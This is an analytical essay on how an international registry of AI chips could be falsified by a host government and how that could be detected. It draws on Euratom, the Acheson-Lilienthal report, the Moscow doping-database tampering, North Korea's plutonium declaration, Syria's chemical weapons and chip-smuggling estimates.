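A detector in another country revealed the mistake. The accounts in Brussels could not have done so, because nobody had entered it. Under the treaty, the Commission and the host state choose the administrator jointly, which is a weakness in the penalty, though it did not matter in this case.

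In the other, more recent case, the European Commission warned a Portuguese nuclear research centre for failing to maintain an accounting system that could report everything it held (*Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802*, 2021). So even after decades of direct reporting, an operator's list could be incomplete without anyone having tried to hide a weapons programme.

Neither case shows what would happen if a government ordered operators to lie. Foreign ownership may offer little protection, because when someone outside Euratom controls an installation, the regulation makes the local management responsible for its reports, and those managers are subject to the host's laws.

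Euratom's rules also change slowly. The Commission put forward the new regulation in its *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023), after an evaluation found that technical change had gradually made the old rules less effective. The regulation took effect in July 2025, and some of its new reporting forms will not apply until October 2028. If a chip registry took five years to change its forms, they would be designed for chips that were no longer sold.

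### Owning the dangerous plants

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not expect that to last. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the State Department on what sort of agreement could prevent an arms race. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of five that wrote it.

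The group first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection would fail if national governments kept running plants that could make bomb material. Much of the work is the same for a power station and a bomb, so a country's peaceful programme could take it most of the way to a weapon. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they would not know how to look for a factory that works on a principle they had never heard of.

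The group's other reasons had to do with people. A single uranium enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters. Good scientists would not want the job, because the motive it offered was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Governments would sometimes threaten, bribe or coerce inspectors, or be accused of it. Each country's suspicion of the others would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

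The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would own the material and run the dangerous plants, wherever they were. Any such plant under national control would then break the agreement, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to work out what a government intended to do with a legal plant.

Baker's review showed that inspection has since worked better at declared plants than Barnard's group expected, although in 2021 the IAEA had fewer inspectors for the whole world than the group wanted for one plant. The argument about expertise is also weaker for chips, because checking a serial number is much easier than understanding a novel chemical process. The group was right to worry about secret programmes, but ownership helps with those only if the owner also controls the supply. The group thought such control was possible because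 uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so control could start at the mines. The nearest equivalent for AI is the small number of factories that can make advanced chips.

Any government with the Authority's plants on its territory could still have seized them. The group required that any plan leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if the plan collapsed. It did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host's army, so it wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones within reach, and the seizure would be a clear warning.

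With chips, that warning would come very late. A government that seized 50,000 H100s in working order could finish a large training run in about a week, unless the owner could disable them remotely. Spreading them evenly would also mean persuading the countries that now have the most chips to give up their lead.

Plutonium and enriched uranium under Euratom safeguards legally belong to the Community, but whoever holds them has an unlimited right to use and consume them. Legal title may help in a court case, but it leaves the material in the holder's physical control.

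### A chip's entries under OHGOOD

The non-profit record-keeper mentioned earlier, OHGOOD (Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database), would combine a central record with direct reporting. GPUs are graphics processors, the type of chip from which many AI chips developed. OHGOOD would not own any chips. Suppose State A joins, still hoping to hide its 50,000 chips.

The manufacturer gives each new chip an identifier and sends the identifier and the chip's details to OHGOOD. For State A's imported chips, this happens abroad, before State A's government can interfere. But the government can still tell its own manufacturer to leave out 50,000 chips, and OHGOOD's records would then be incomplete even though every entry was true.

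To make identifiers hard to forge, the proposal suggests building a small secure component into each chip. It would hold a secret key that the chip could use to prove it is genuine. A separate component of this kind costs less than a dollar, compared with $40,000 or more for an AI chip, but the proposal calls for putting it on the same piece of silicon so that nobody can swap it. This method should work well for imported chips. However, State A's own factory would presumably install the keys in the chips it makes, and could keep copies for the government.

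When an owner sells a chip, the buyer has to confirm the transfer, so that the seller can't report a sale and keep the chip. Ideally the seller confirms as well, and both must have proved who they are and who ultimately controls them. State A can therefore no longer invent or backdate a sale to an obscure foreign company by itself, because OHGOOD holds the earlier entries and someone abroad has to confirm. It could still set up a foreign front company to confirm the sale, but that takes more work and leaves a trail outside the country. If the buyer and seller are both in State A, the government can tell them what to confirm.

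The parties would have about seven days to report a transfer, and cloud companies would have about as long to report who was renting their chips. That is reasonable for paperwork, but a large training run could finish within that time.

The registry would stop tracking some chips when they went to low-risk buyers, such as a person who wants one graphics card for games. The proposal would keep tracking chips that cost $40,000 or more and chips designed almost solely for AI. This closes most of the loophole, provided price isn't the only test, since used chips get cheaper.

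Finally, the owner reports a chip as destroyed, broken, lost or stolen, and OHGOOD may investigate if the numbers are large. It expects few such reports, because owners usually sell old chips instead of destroying them. If State A reported 50,000 chips as scrapped in one month, the report would draw questions. If it reported 10,000 a year for five years, or 1% of its stock each year, the losses might pass for ordinary breakage.

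To encourage honest reporting, the proposal suggests a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price. The maker would pay it, and the chip's owner would get it back in instalments over five years, losing part of it if a random check found false data. On a $40,000 chip the deposit is $2,000, which is enough to matter to a company. But State A would be risking at most $100 million to hide 50,000 chips worth $2 billion, and nobody would have paid a deposit on the chips its factory never registered.

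The proposal also relies on national regulators to keep the register accurate, investigate missing entries and help international inspectors. State A's government would therefore still be in charge of checking the records, even though it no longer holds them.

The table compares what State A could still do under each arrangement.

| State A's option | National accounting | International master record | Direct reporting | International ownership |
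|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly rewrite an old entry | Yes, except in reports already sent | No | No | No |
| Alter a company's report on its way to the body | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Order a company to report falsely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only about chips the body never received |
| Keep inspectors out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by shutting the body out of its own sites |
| Take the chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but openly |

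Direct reporting helps mainly with imported chips and does little to stop State A's best plan, which was to take the 50,000 chips from its own production. Ownership by the international body would stop that only if the body both took delivery at the factory gate and had its own people watching what the factory made.

### Archives, premises and servers

International organisations have some legal protection from the states that host them. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's premises and archives inviolable, and its property immune from search and confiscation. Agreements for other organisations contain similar terms, and a chip agreement could too. Under such terms, police in the host state could not lawfully enter the registry's offices without permission, and a judge there could not order staff to hand over or change an entry.

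These rules protect only what the organisation owns or holds. A data centre's logs, a chip factory's production figures and the customs service's files all remain under State A's law. If a company in State A sends the organisation a false report, the rules protect that report as they would a true one.

The protection also depends on the host's willingness to respect it. An international body has no army, and it relies on the host for electricity, a network connection and police protection. If the host breaks the rules, the body can usually seek arbitration or an opinion from the International Court of Justice, but neither will stop a search that is already under way. Embassies have similar and much older protection, but in November 1979 Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran, and their government later approved the occupation. In December the court ordered Iran to free the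 hostages, and the following May it ruled against Iran, but Iran held the last of them until January 1981.

It therefore makes sense to keep the authoritative records away from any government with much to gain from changing them. The IAEA is based in Vienna, and Austria has no working nuclear power stations. A chip registry could similarly be based in a country with few AI chips. State A could still stop new entries from leaving its territory, but the servers holding the records would be elsewhere.

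A small host may give in to pressure from a large neighbour, so the registry should have a second site in a country with different allies. Estonia already keeps backups of important state databases abroad, in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that protects the site much like an embassy. The registry should also own its machines, because renting space from an American cloud company would give the United States some power over the records wherever the servers were.

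### Why governments might refuse

Sovereignty is the most serious obstacle. Twenty-seven countries accept Euratom's rules, so states can agree to let their companies report directly to an international body. But those countries also share a court and a single market, and the rules exempt material that France, the only one of them with nuclear weapons, has assigned to defence. If a chip agreement had the same exemption, State A could assign its 50,000 chips to its armed forces instead of hiding them.

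A state can also take its records back by leaving the international body. Britain left Euratom in 2020, and its nuclear operators now send their accounting reports to the national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR 2025). A state can also refuse to join. The Soviet Union opposed the version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan that the United States took to the United Nations in 1946, and the Authority was never set up. Rival powers would probably find it easier to accept something like the MIRI draft treaty, in which each state submits its own register, though that leaves more room for cheating.

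Governments may also fear that a registry would give an enemy a list of targets. The OHGOOD proposal concedes that even if the registry omitted addresses, someone might match its entries with ship and aircraft tracking data to find chips in transit. It suggests delaying publication or limiting access to sensitive details, yet it would make the registry public by default. Public access by default seems hard to defend for a registry that lists locations, especially since Israel and the United States attacked declared Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

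On the other hand, the attackers already knew where those sites were, and a large data centre is difficult to hide from satellites. National accounting has the same problem once inspectors receive the addresses. Direct custody adds the danger that a single break-in exposes every member's chips at once. The body could reduce that danger by holding cryptographic commitments (short codes that fix the content of a record without revealing it) and asking for the record itself only when it inspects a site.

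Weaker states have reason to worry about who would control the body. The 1946 plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority started work, and it let the United States decide later when to stop. A chip registry would raise a similar suspicion, because five of the six companies whose reports could start it are American. Washington could press them to leave out chips it wanted kept secret, which would be host-state capture by the largest supplier. Mixed staff, shared funding and a right for every member to examine the entries would help, but they would not show the body any chips that an American company had agreed not to report.

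Cost is a weaker objection, at least to record-keeping. The database would be cheap compared with inspections, which any credible registry needs whoever holds the records. Euratom also lets some small users send one report a year instead of twelve, and a national authority can report for a group of them if their combined stock stays below a fixed limit. A chip registry could treat universities with a dozen chips the same way, with a similar limit so that State A could not divide 50,000 chips among thousands of small users. Cost is a stronger objection to international ownership of the chips. At $40,000 each, State A's million chips would cost an international body $40 billion to buy, excluding buildings and electricity.

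## How domestic records are falsified and how this has been found out

A government that can give orders to chip makers, data centres and customs officers can falsify a chip registry in five ways. It can leave chips out of its first declaration, enter false details, report exits that never happened, change old entries, or show different versions of the registry to different readers. Moving the records to an international body would stop some of these but do almost nothing about others.

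Governments have falsified other records that outsiders relied on, and investigators have explained three cases in some detail. Someone altered the database of a Moscow drug-testing laboratory while the Russian state controlled it. North Korea understated its plutonium, and Syria left chemical weapons off its declaration.

### Five kinds of falsification

*Omission* means leaving chips out of the declaration. Nothing else in the registry contradicts it, so the evidence has to come from outside, such as a supplier's sales record, a satellite image of an undeclared data centre or an employee's disclosure. Direct international custody helps with imported chips but hardly helps with those made domestically.

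A state can also list a chip but enter *false details*, such as the wrong address, owner or model. An inspector who sees the chip can disprove most of these on the spot. An international body could not stop states from submitting false entries, but it could compare entries from all its members, so it would notice if the same serial number appeared in two countries. A national registrar would miss this because it sees only one country's entries.

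A *false exit* is a record that a chip has been exported, scrapped or lost when the state still has it. If the state claims to have exported the chip, the country that supposedly received it can contradict the claim. If the state claims the chip was scrapped or lost, there is no buyer to ask, but the false record might be exposed by a loss rate far above what other countries report for the same model, or by the chip turning up later in a working computer. An international body would record false exits if it relied on the state's reports alone, so it could refuse to close an entry until another country or one of its own inspectors had confirmed the exit.

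*Rewriting* changes an existing entry. For example, a state might backdate a sale to make it appear to predate the agreement. Tamper-evident records would show that an entry had been changed, and an older copy kept out of the state's reach would show the original. Direct custody prevents rewriting better than it prevents any other kind of falsification, because the host state can no longer edit the database, although it can still try to recruit someone who can.

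Finally, a state can keep *double records*, with one version for inspectors and another for its own use or for other readers. A data centre might declare 40,000 chips to the registrar and insure 45,000. People discover this by comparing the versions, so they need both. With an international master record, every member with access sees the same registry. But a company can still keep the true figures in a private file and send false ones abroad, and the Moscow laboratory did something very similar.

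### Missing chips and unlisted chips

Omission is the hardest kind to detect because random checks, the inspectors' most efficient tool, do not work on it. If State A lists all 1,000,000 of its chips but cannot produce 50,000 of them, 100 random checks will almost certainly expose it:

*Chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%*

Now suppose State A never listed the 50,000 missing chips. The list has 950,000 entries, all true, so the chance that 100 checks find a missing chip is 1 − 1^100 = 0. The chance would still be zero if inspectors checked every entry.

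A clean result can therefore mislead. Suppose an inspectorate initially thinks there is a 20% chance that State A has listed 50,000 chips it cannot produce, and separately a 20% chance that it has left 50,000 off the list. After 100 clean checks, the first suspicion should fall to about 0.15%. The second should stay at 20%, because a state that had omitted chips would pass the checks as easily as an honest one. If the inspectorate then announced only that State A had passed, many governments would probably drop both suspicions.

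Inspectors could instead pick chips in a server room and check whether each is on the list. This won't find the unlisted chips if State A keeps them in a separate building, no matter how many chips inspectors check elsewhere. If State A spread them evenly among the listed ones, one chip in 20 would have no entry, and 100 checks would again find at least one about 99% of the time, but State A has no reason to mix them.

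Serial numbers might reveal unregistered chips. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production quite accurately from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If State A's factory numbered its chips consecutively and registered 250,000 of them, a chip numbered 290,000 would suggest that some had not been registered. This method works only if someone other than State A controls the numbering, which is doubtful for chips made domestically.

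Another difficulty with omission is that an entry nobody made leaves nothing to recover, whereas deleting or changing an entry often leaves traces on the computer that held it, as the Moscow case shows.

### A Moscow laboratory with two sets of results

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a Swiss foundation, coordinates drug testing in sport. Its Russian counterpart is the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA). Until 2015, one accredited laboratory in Moscow tested Russian athletes' urine. It kept the results in its own database, LIMS, and also entered them in ADAMS, an international database that WADA runs. Entering results in ADAMS was much like direct reporting to an international record.

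The most detailed account of the falsification is the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020), an award by three arbitrators who had more than 48,000 pages of submissions and evidence. It draws on two reports by Richard McLaren, a law professor whom WADA had appointed to investigate. McLaren found that when a first screening suggested doping, a go-between got the athlete's name from RUSADA and passed it to Russia's deputy sports minister. If the deputy minister decided to protect the athlete, the laboratory stopped testing the sample and reported it as negative in ADAMS, WADA's database. Staff then also falsified the result in LIMS, the laboratory's own database. WADA (2021) dates the scheme from at least 2011 to 2015.

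International custody of ADAMS did not prevent this, because the false results came from the laboratory itself. Comparing ADAMS with the laboratory's own database, LIMS, exposed them. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of LIMS data covering January 2012 to August 2015. The copy contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had neither followed up nor reported to ADAMS, so the staff had evidently not removed all the incriminating data from LIMS.

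WADA now wanted the laboratory's original data. The Russian Investigative Committee, a federal police agency whose chairman the president appoints and dismisses, by then controlled the laboratory. Russian officials at first refused to release the stored urine samples because they were potential evidence in a criminal case. In September 2018 WADA lifted RUSADA's suspension on condition that RUSADA and the sports ministry get it an authentic copy of the data by the end of the year. A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but could not agree on terms of access. A second team gained access on 10 January 2019 and spent a week copying more than 23 terabytes.

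The Russian side therefore had more than three months' warning. The table shows the main changes to the laboratory's computers that the arbitrators found.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | The system administrator set the LIMS clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups and overwrote free space on the main disk |
| 1–9 January 2019 | Nearly 20,000 files and folders disappeared from the LIMS server and the testing instruments' computers |
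| 8 January 2019 | With the clock set to May 2015, an older version of the database replaced the existing one |
| 9 January 2019 | The databases for 2008 to 2011 disappeared |
| 16 January 2019 | With WADA's team in the middle of its copying, a second server lost the contents of its free space |

Because of the false clock settings, much of this seemed to date from 2015, when the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, was still in charge or had only just left. He had since revealed the doping scheme to the press. The administrator also deleted the logs of what he had done, but when he tried to return the clock to 8 January, he confused the day with the month and set it to 1 August.

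Someone also tampered with laboratory staff's LIMS messages to one another. Among more than 11,000 messages, they reworded three, invented ten and deleted 25. One of the altered messages, a short note from 2013, became a long proposal to include a colleague in a scheme to extort money from athletes. The new messages made Rodchenkov and his deputy look like the extortionists. The deleted ones implicated a colleague who had been giving evidence against Rodchenkov. In August 2019 Russia's sports minister pointed WADA to the forged messages as proof that Rodchenkov was to blame.

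### How the investigators found the changes

The whistleblower's copy gave WADA an earlier version to compare with the one it had collected in Moscow. The experts also had complete copies of the server disks, which proved even more useful. Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. WADA's investigators and two forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne searched this space and recovered parts of older databases.

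A recovered backup from 6 January 2019 contained incriminating results and matched the whistleblower's copy. Those results were gone from a second recovered backup, dated 9 January, which matched the version WADA had collected. For example, a hormone ratio in a female athlete's 2013 sample was more than 4:1 in the first backup but 2.3:1 in the second, which was too low to trigger an investigation.

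The forged messages had other faults:

- Their identification numbers did not follow the order of their dates.
- A recovered log still had the original wording.
- Some of the new texts were too long for the space that the old ones had occupied, so the software had split them in two, which it had done with no other message.

The administrator said he had been repairing an unstable system. Russian experts added that he had deleted the backups to make room on the disk. But the disk was about 93% empty, and a technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign of instability. The administrator did not appear for cross-examination, reportedly because he had pneumonia, and the arbitrators gave his written statement very little weight. They also thought an honest administrator would have told WADA about such large changes as soon as its team arrived.

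RUSADA's expert, Paul Wang, made the better objection that nobody could show where the whistleblower's copy had come from or whether anyone had altered it. WADA had also withheld some of its files to protect the source. Any leaked copy has this weakness, but it did not matter much here because the same contents turned up in the deleted space of the Moscow server. When WADA's lawyer asked how they could have got there if the copy was a forgery, Wang could not offer a plausible explanation.

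The Court of Arbitration for Sport decided that the evidence from the disks was enough, without the whistleblower's copy, to prove a breach and to prove that somebody had rewritten the three messages. The arbitrators did use the copy for the ten inventions and 25 deletions. WADA demanded the original data only after it had received the copy, so without the leak there might have been no disks to examine.

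When the administrator overwrote parts of the disks, whatever was left of the deleted files there was permanently destroyed. According to the award, nobody will ever know how many cheating athletes or officials may have escaped. SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned* reports that WADA's experts still recovered a great deal. By April 2026 the investigation had led to 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes in 22 sports, according to The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). Because the total number of cheats is unknown, so is the share who were sanctioned.

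A chip inspectorate might have none of the advantages that WADA had. WADA got its second copy of the data by luck. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport* credits whistleblower testimony as well as forensic data for the cases in athletics. WADA also received 2,262 stored samples that it could retest, whereas inspectors cannot re-examine a chip that has left the country or is said to have left.

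Access to the disks is the advantage that an agreement could most easily reproduce. Under national accounting, State A would normally send the inspectorate a finished list, which it could prepare on a clean machine and which would contain no deleted data to recover. Inspectors would need the right to copy the disks of the computers that produced the list. Data centre owners would object if the same machines held customers' data, so the agreement should require them to keep their chip accounts on separate machines. Even then, forensic work is a poor substitute for receiving each entry when it is made. WADA's investigation of one laboratory took more than 6,000 hours.

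### An agency that never had the data

RUSADA argued that it could not have handed over authentic data because it had no authority over the laboratory. RUSADA (2021) also objected that its punishment rested entirely on data it had never had access to. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of altering anything, and the arbitrators noted that the changes had happened while the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory. RUSADA's own director general had publicly accepted that someone had changed the database.

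The arbitrators held RUSADA responsible anyway. It had accepted a duty to *procure* the data, which they took to mean that it was answerable for the result even if others had to deliver it. They agreed with WADA that the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could escape by blaming its government, because any government willing to interfere could then do so without consequences. But they halved the sanctions period WADA had asked for, from four years to two. RUSADA still disputed the findings on data manipulation but announced that it would not challenge the award (RUSADA, 2021).

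RUSADA seems to have been right that it was innocent, but the arbitrators also seem to have been right to hold it responsible. A chip registrar in State A could likewise have honest staff and no power over the police officers who had taken its servers. If the agreement excused State A whenever its registrar was innocent, State A would keep the registrar out of any falsification. A treaty between governments can deal with this more fairly than WADA could, because the state itself signs it. The treaty could hold the state responsible for the registry's contents no matter which company, agency or official had changed them.

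But holding someone responsible does not recover the records. The award also required RUSADA to do everything possible to find the authentic data. According to Athletics Illustrated, RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over the data.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May it gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. The IAEA began inspections that month to check whether the report was correct and complete. North Korea had declared less than 100 grams of plutonium. According to the United Nations, North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990 and had never separated any more.

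To obtain plutonium, technicians dissolve used reactor fuel and separate it into plutonium and liquid waste. Inspectors sampled both at the plant where North Korea had done this. Plutonium comes in several forms, or isotopes, whose proportions depend largely on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Traces of plutonium left in the waste should therefore have the same proportions as the plutonium separated in the same operation. One isotope slowly decays into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium already there, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the separation took place.

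The samples did not fit North Korea's account. They pointed to several operations, apparently in 1989, 1990 and 1991. According to the IAEA, the waste implied undeclared plutonium, and the declared plutonium implied waste that inspectors had not seen. Discussion resolved some smaller inconsistencies, but not these.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases, because inspectors detected an omission using only what the state had shown them. North Korea presumably did not realise how much a laboratory could learn from small samples. But the analysis did not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to a few grams, which would have been militarily irrelevant, or several kilograms, which might have been enough for a bomb. Inspectors needed to see more waste to find out, but North Korea refused and later expelled them.

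The plutonium itself contained evidence of its history, but AI chips provide much less. If State A omits 50,000 chips from its registry, examining the other 950,000 won't reveal the omission, because each chip is a separate object. There are some rough equivalents to the waste. Electricity meters might record more power than the declared chips could use, but only if the hidden chips share a power supply with the declared ones. An unusually capable AI model might also suggest that a state had more computing power than it declared. But the state could keep the model secret or attribute its capability to better algorithms, and no laboratory test would show whether that explanation was true.

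Direct custody would not have helped in North Korea, since the plant's managers would have sent the IAEA the same false figure as the government. The IAEA notes that the reactor had been running since 1986, so the first report also had to cover six years that no inspector had observed. A chip registry's first declarations would pose the same problem, because they would cover chips that companies had bought, sold and scrapped for years before anyone had to report them. State A would probably find it easiest to omit chips at that point, because the inspectorate would have no earlier count for comparison.

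*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995), a study for the US Congress, discusses North Korea alongside Iraq's secret programme. Inspectors did better in North Korea largely because they could analyse material from the hidden activity, whereas in Iraq they had been measuring uranium unrelated to the secret programme.

### Syria's chemical weapons

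Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, shortly after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the IAEA's counterpart for chemical weapons, oversaw their removal and destruction.

Inspectors soon had reason to think that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was false, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In April 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The government must therefore have kept undeclared sarin or an undeclared means of making it. In 2020 the OPCW concluded that Syria had made nerve agents, or loaded them into weapons, at a plant that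 it had declared was never used for either purpose.

By late 2024 the inspectors had raised 26 problems with the declaration and resolved only seven of them. They had known for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not say where the missing weapons were, and the government had little reason to tell them.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that an OPCW team that went to Syria in May 2026 found undeclared chemical munitions, related materials and extensive documentation. The munitions included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) says the inspectors made the discovery with Syria's new authorities, and warns that other stocks might fall into the wrong hands.

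The new government has benefited from being open. In July the OPCW restored the voting rights it had suspended in 2021, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, and the OPCW had confirmed it (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). On 24 November the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). That last report comes from the Syrian state news agency, which has an obvious interest in contrasting the new government with Assad's. Still, the bombs and rockets are physical evidence, and they confirm that the old declaration was badly incomplete.

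This success probably owed less to the inspectors' methods than to the change of government in the host state. A new government often gains by exposing what the old one hid, and it can open buildings and question former officials. Negotiators drafting a chip agreement cannot count on such a change. If State A's government is stable, its successors may have reason to hide the same things.

The discovery also came more than twelve years after the false declaration. The rockets and bombs were still worth finding because old weapons can kill people. Hidden AI chips would mostly be obsolete after twelve years, and the state would long since have used them.

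The documents may be more instructive than the weapons, because a state that hides things from inspectors usually still has to keep track of them itself. State A would need private records of where the 50,000 chips were, who repaired them and how much electricity they needed, and perhaps dozens of people would see the true figures. In Syria, such papers reached inspectors after the government had fallen. In Moscow, one person copied a database and got it to WADA while the government was still in power, less than three years after the last results in it. For a chip registry, a leak like the one in Moscow would be much better than one like Syria's, but it would still come too late to stop a training run.

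## Evidence the host state does not control

An inspectorate can't count on a leak like the one from Moscow, but it can arrange in advance to receive records from outside the host state. The most useful of these is probably the *supplier record*, a chip maker's or exporter's record of what it produced and shipped, and to whom. If the supplier keeps this record abroad, the host government cannot edit it and may not know what it contains.

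Shipping documents have contradicted a government's account before. Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but Baker notes that the documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

### How the IAEA matches shipments

When nuclear material moves between two sites, the IAEA receives one report of the shipment and another of its arrival, and tries to pair them. It calls this *transit matching*. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow et al., 2016) states that the IAEA received reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 concerned transfers. The IAEA's software automatically paired about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones.

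IAEA staff try to match the rest by hand, and *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* notes that few people are available to do this. The 25% is therefore the share that needs no human attention, and the share eventually matched is presumably much higher. But Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving unmatched transfers open for months, years or even decades, which suggests that some stay open that long.

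Most of the causes they describe are innocent. A receiver weighs the material again and reports its own figure, or gives the batch a new name. A shipper enters the code of a plant that has closed. A ship develops engine trouble and returns to port with cargo that the exporting country has already reported as shipped. The nuclear powers report many of their transfers voluntarily, so one side may report a shipment that the other doesn't.

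Gilligan and colleagues want to raise the match rate by having receivers report the shipper's weight and batch name first, then check the delivery and file any correction. This is sensible for honest states, but a chip registry should be careful about adopting it. If a data centre could copy the seller's list of serial numbers without opening the crates, the two records would match whatever the crates contained.

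The high domestic rate is also weaker evidence of accurate reporting than it appears. One likely reason for it is that a single national authority can compare both reports and fix any discrepancy before sending them to Vienna. In a captured state, that authority could also make two false reports agree. Foreign matches are harder to make, but only they test a government's reporting, because another state files the second report.

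### Forty thousand chips to explain

Matching should be easier for chips than for uranium, because inspectors can compare serial numbers, which don't change in transit, instead of weighing material. Suppose foreign suppliers record 700,000 chips shipped to State A, but State A's register shows only 660,000 imports, leaving 40,000 to be explained. If both sides report serial numbers, the inspectorate also knows which chips are missing from the register, who sold them and which companies should have received them.

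Some chips may still be at sea, buyers may have returned faulty ones, and others may be in a warehouse just outside the border. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. If a supplier had recorded those chips as shipped to the mainland, the two accounts would have differed by about 600,000 without anyone lying.

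An agreement would therefore need to define when a chip counts as having arrived and set a deadline after which an unmatched chip triggers an investigation. The deadline should be days or weeks, because a large training run can finish in that time.

State A would be foolish to leave such a gap, though, because it could register all 700,000 imports truthfully and get its extra chips through a third country or from its own factory.

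### What supplier records miss

A chip maker knows its first customer, but an AI chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Tavenner explains. Smuggling into China, in breach of American export controls, shows how often tracking fails along this chain.

The figure of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 fits the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which is 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has a similar-looking figure of 452,000, but it measures computing power in H100-equivalents and is not a count of chips.)

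Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach its estimate, giving more weight to the first. In the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the amount each seemed to sell, then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use dealers.

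The weak point is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Its actual model runs thousands of random simulations, but a rough version of the first calculation shows how much depends on that assumption:

*157,000 alleged × 0.8 accurate ÷ 0.25 detected ≈ 500,000*

The answer would be 157,000 with a detection rate of 80% and about 1.3 million with a rate of 10%. Even 157,000 is three times the number of chips that State A wants to hide.

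The purchases of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, come close to a real matching test. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if every chip was where it should have been, Nvidia's first audit failed to locate more than a third of them.

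Megaspeed was reportedly on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list from June 2025 but kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). A chip registry would therefore need records from server makers and resellers as well as the chip maker. McGuire also sees a risk in leaving enforcement to private companies, and a supplier that profits from a sale does have a reason not to ask where the chips are going.

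Customs records can fill some of the gaps. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces smuggling routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records.

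In both studies, much of the evidence came from the country that received the chips. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so Chinese customs officers and universities had little reason to hide them. A government that secretly meant to break a promise to declare every chip would hide them, and the exporting country's record might be missing too, as it apparently was in Malaysia. Matching requires accurate records from at least one of the two countries. In November 2026, the United States began to require export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This should at least create another record outside the receiving country.

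### Chips made at home

State A would do best to take its 50,000 chips from the 300,000 it makes at home. No foreign seller has records that could be used to check those chips, and every import would still match its seller's records.

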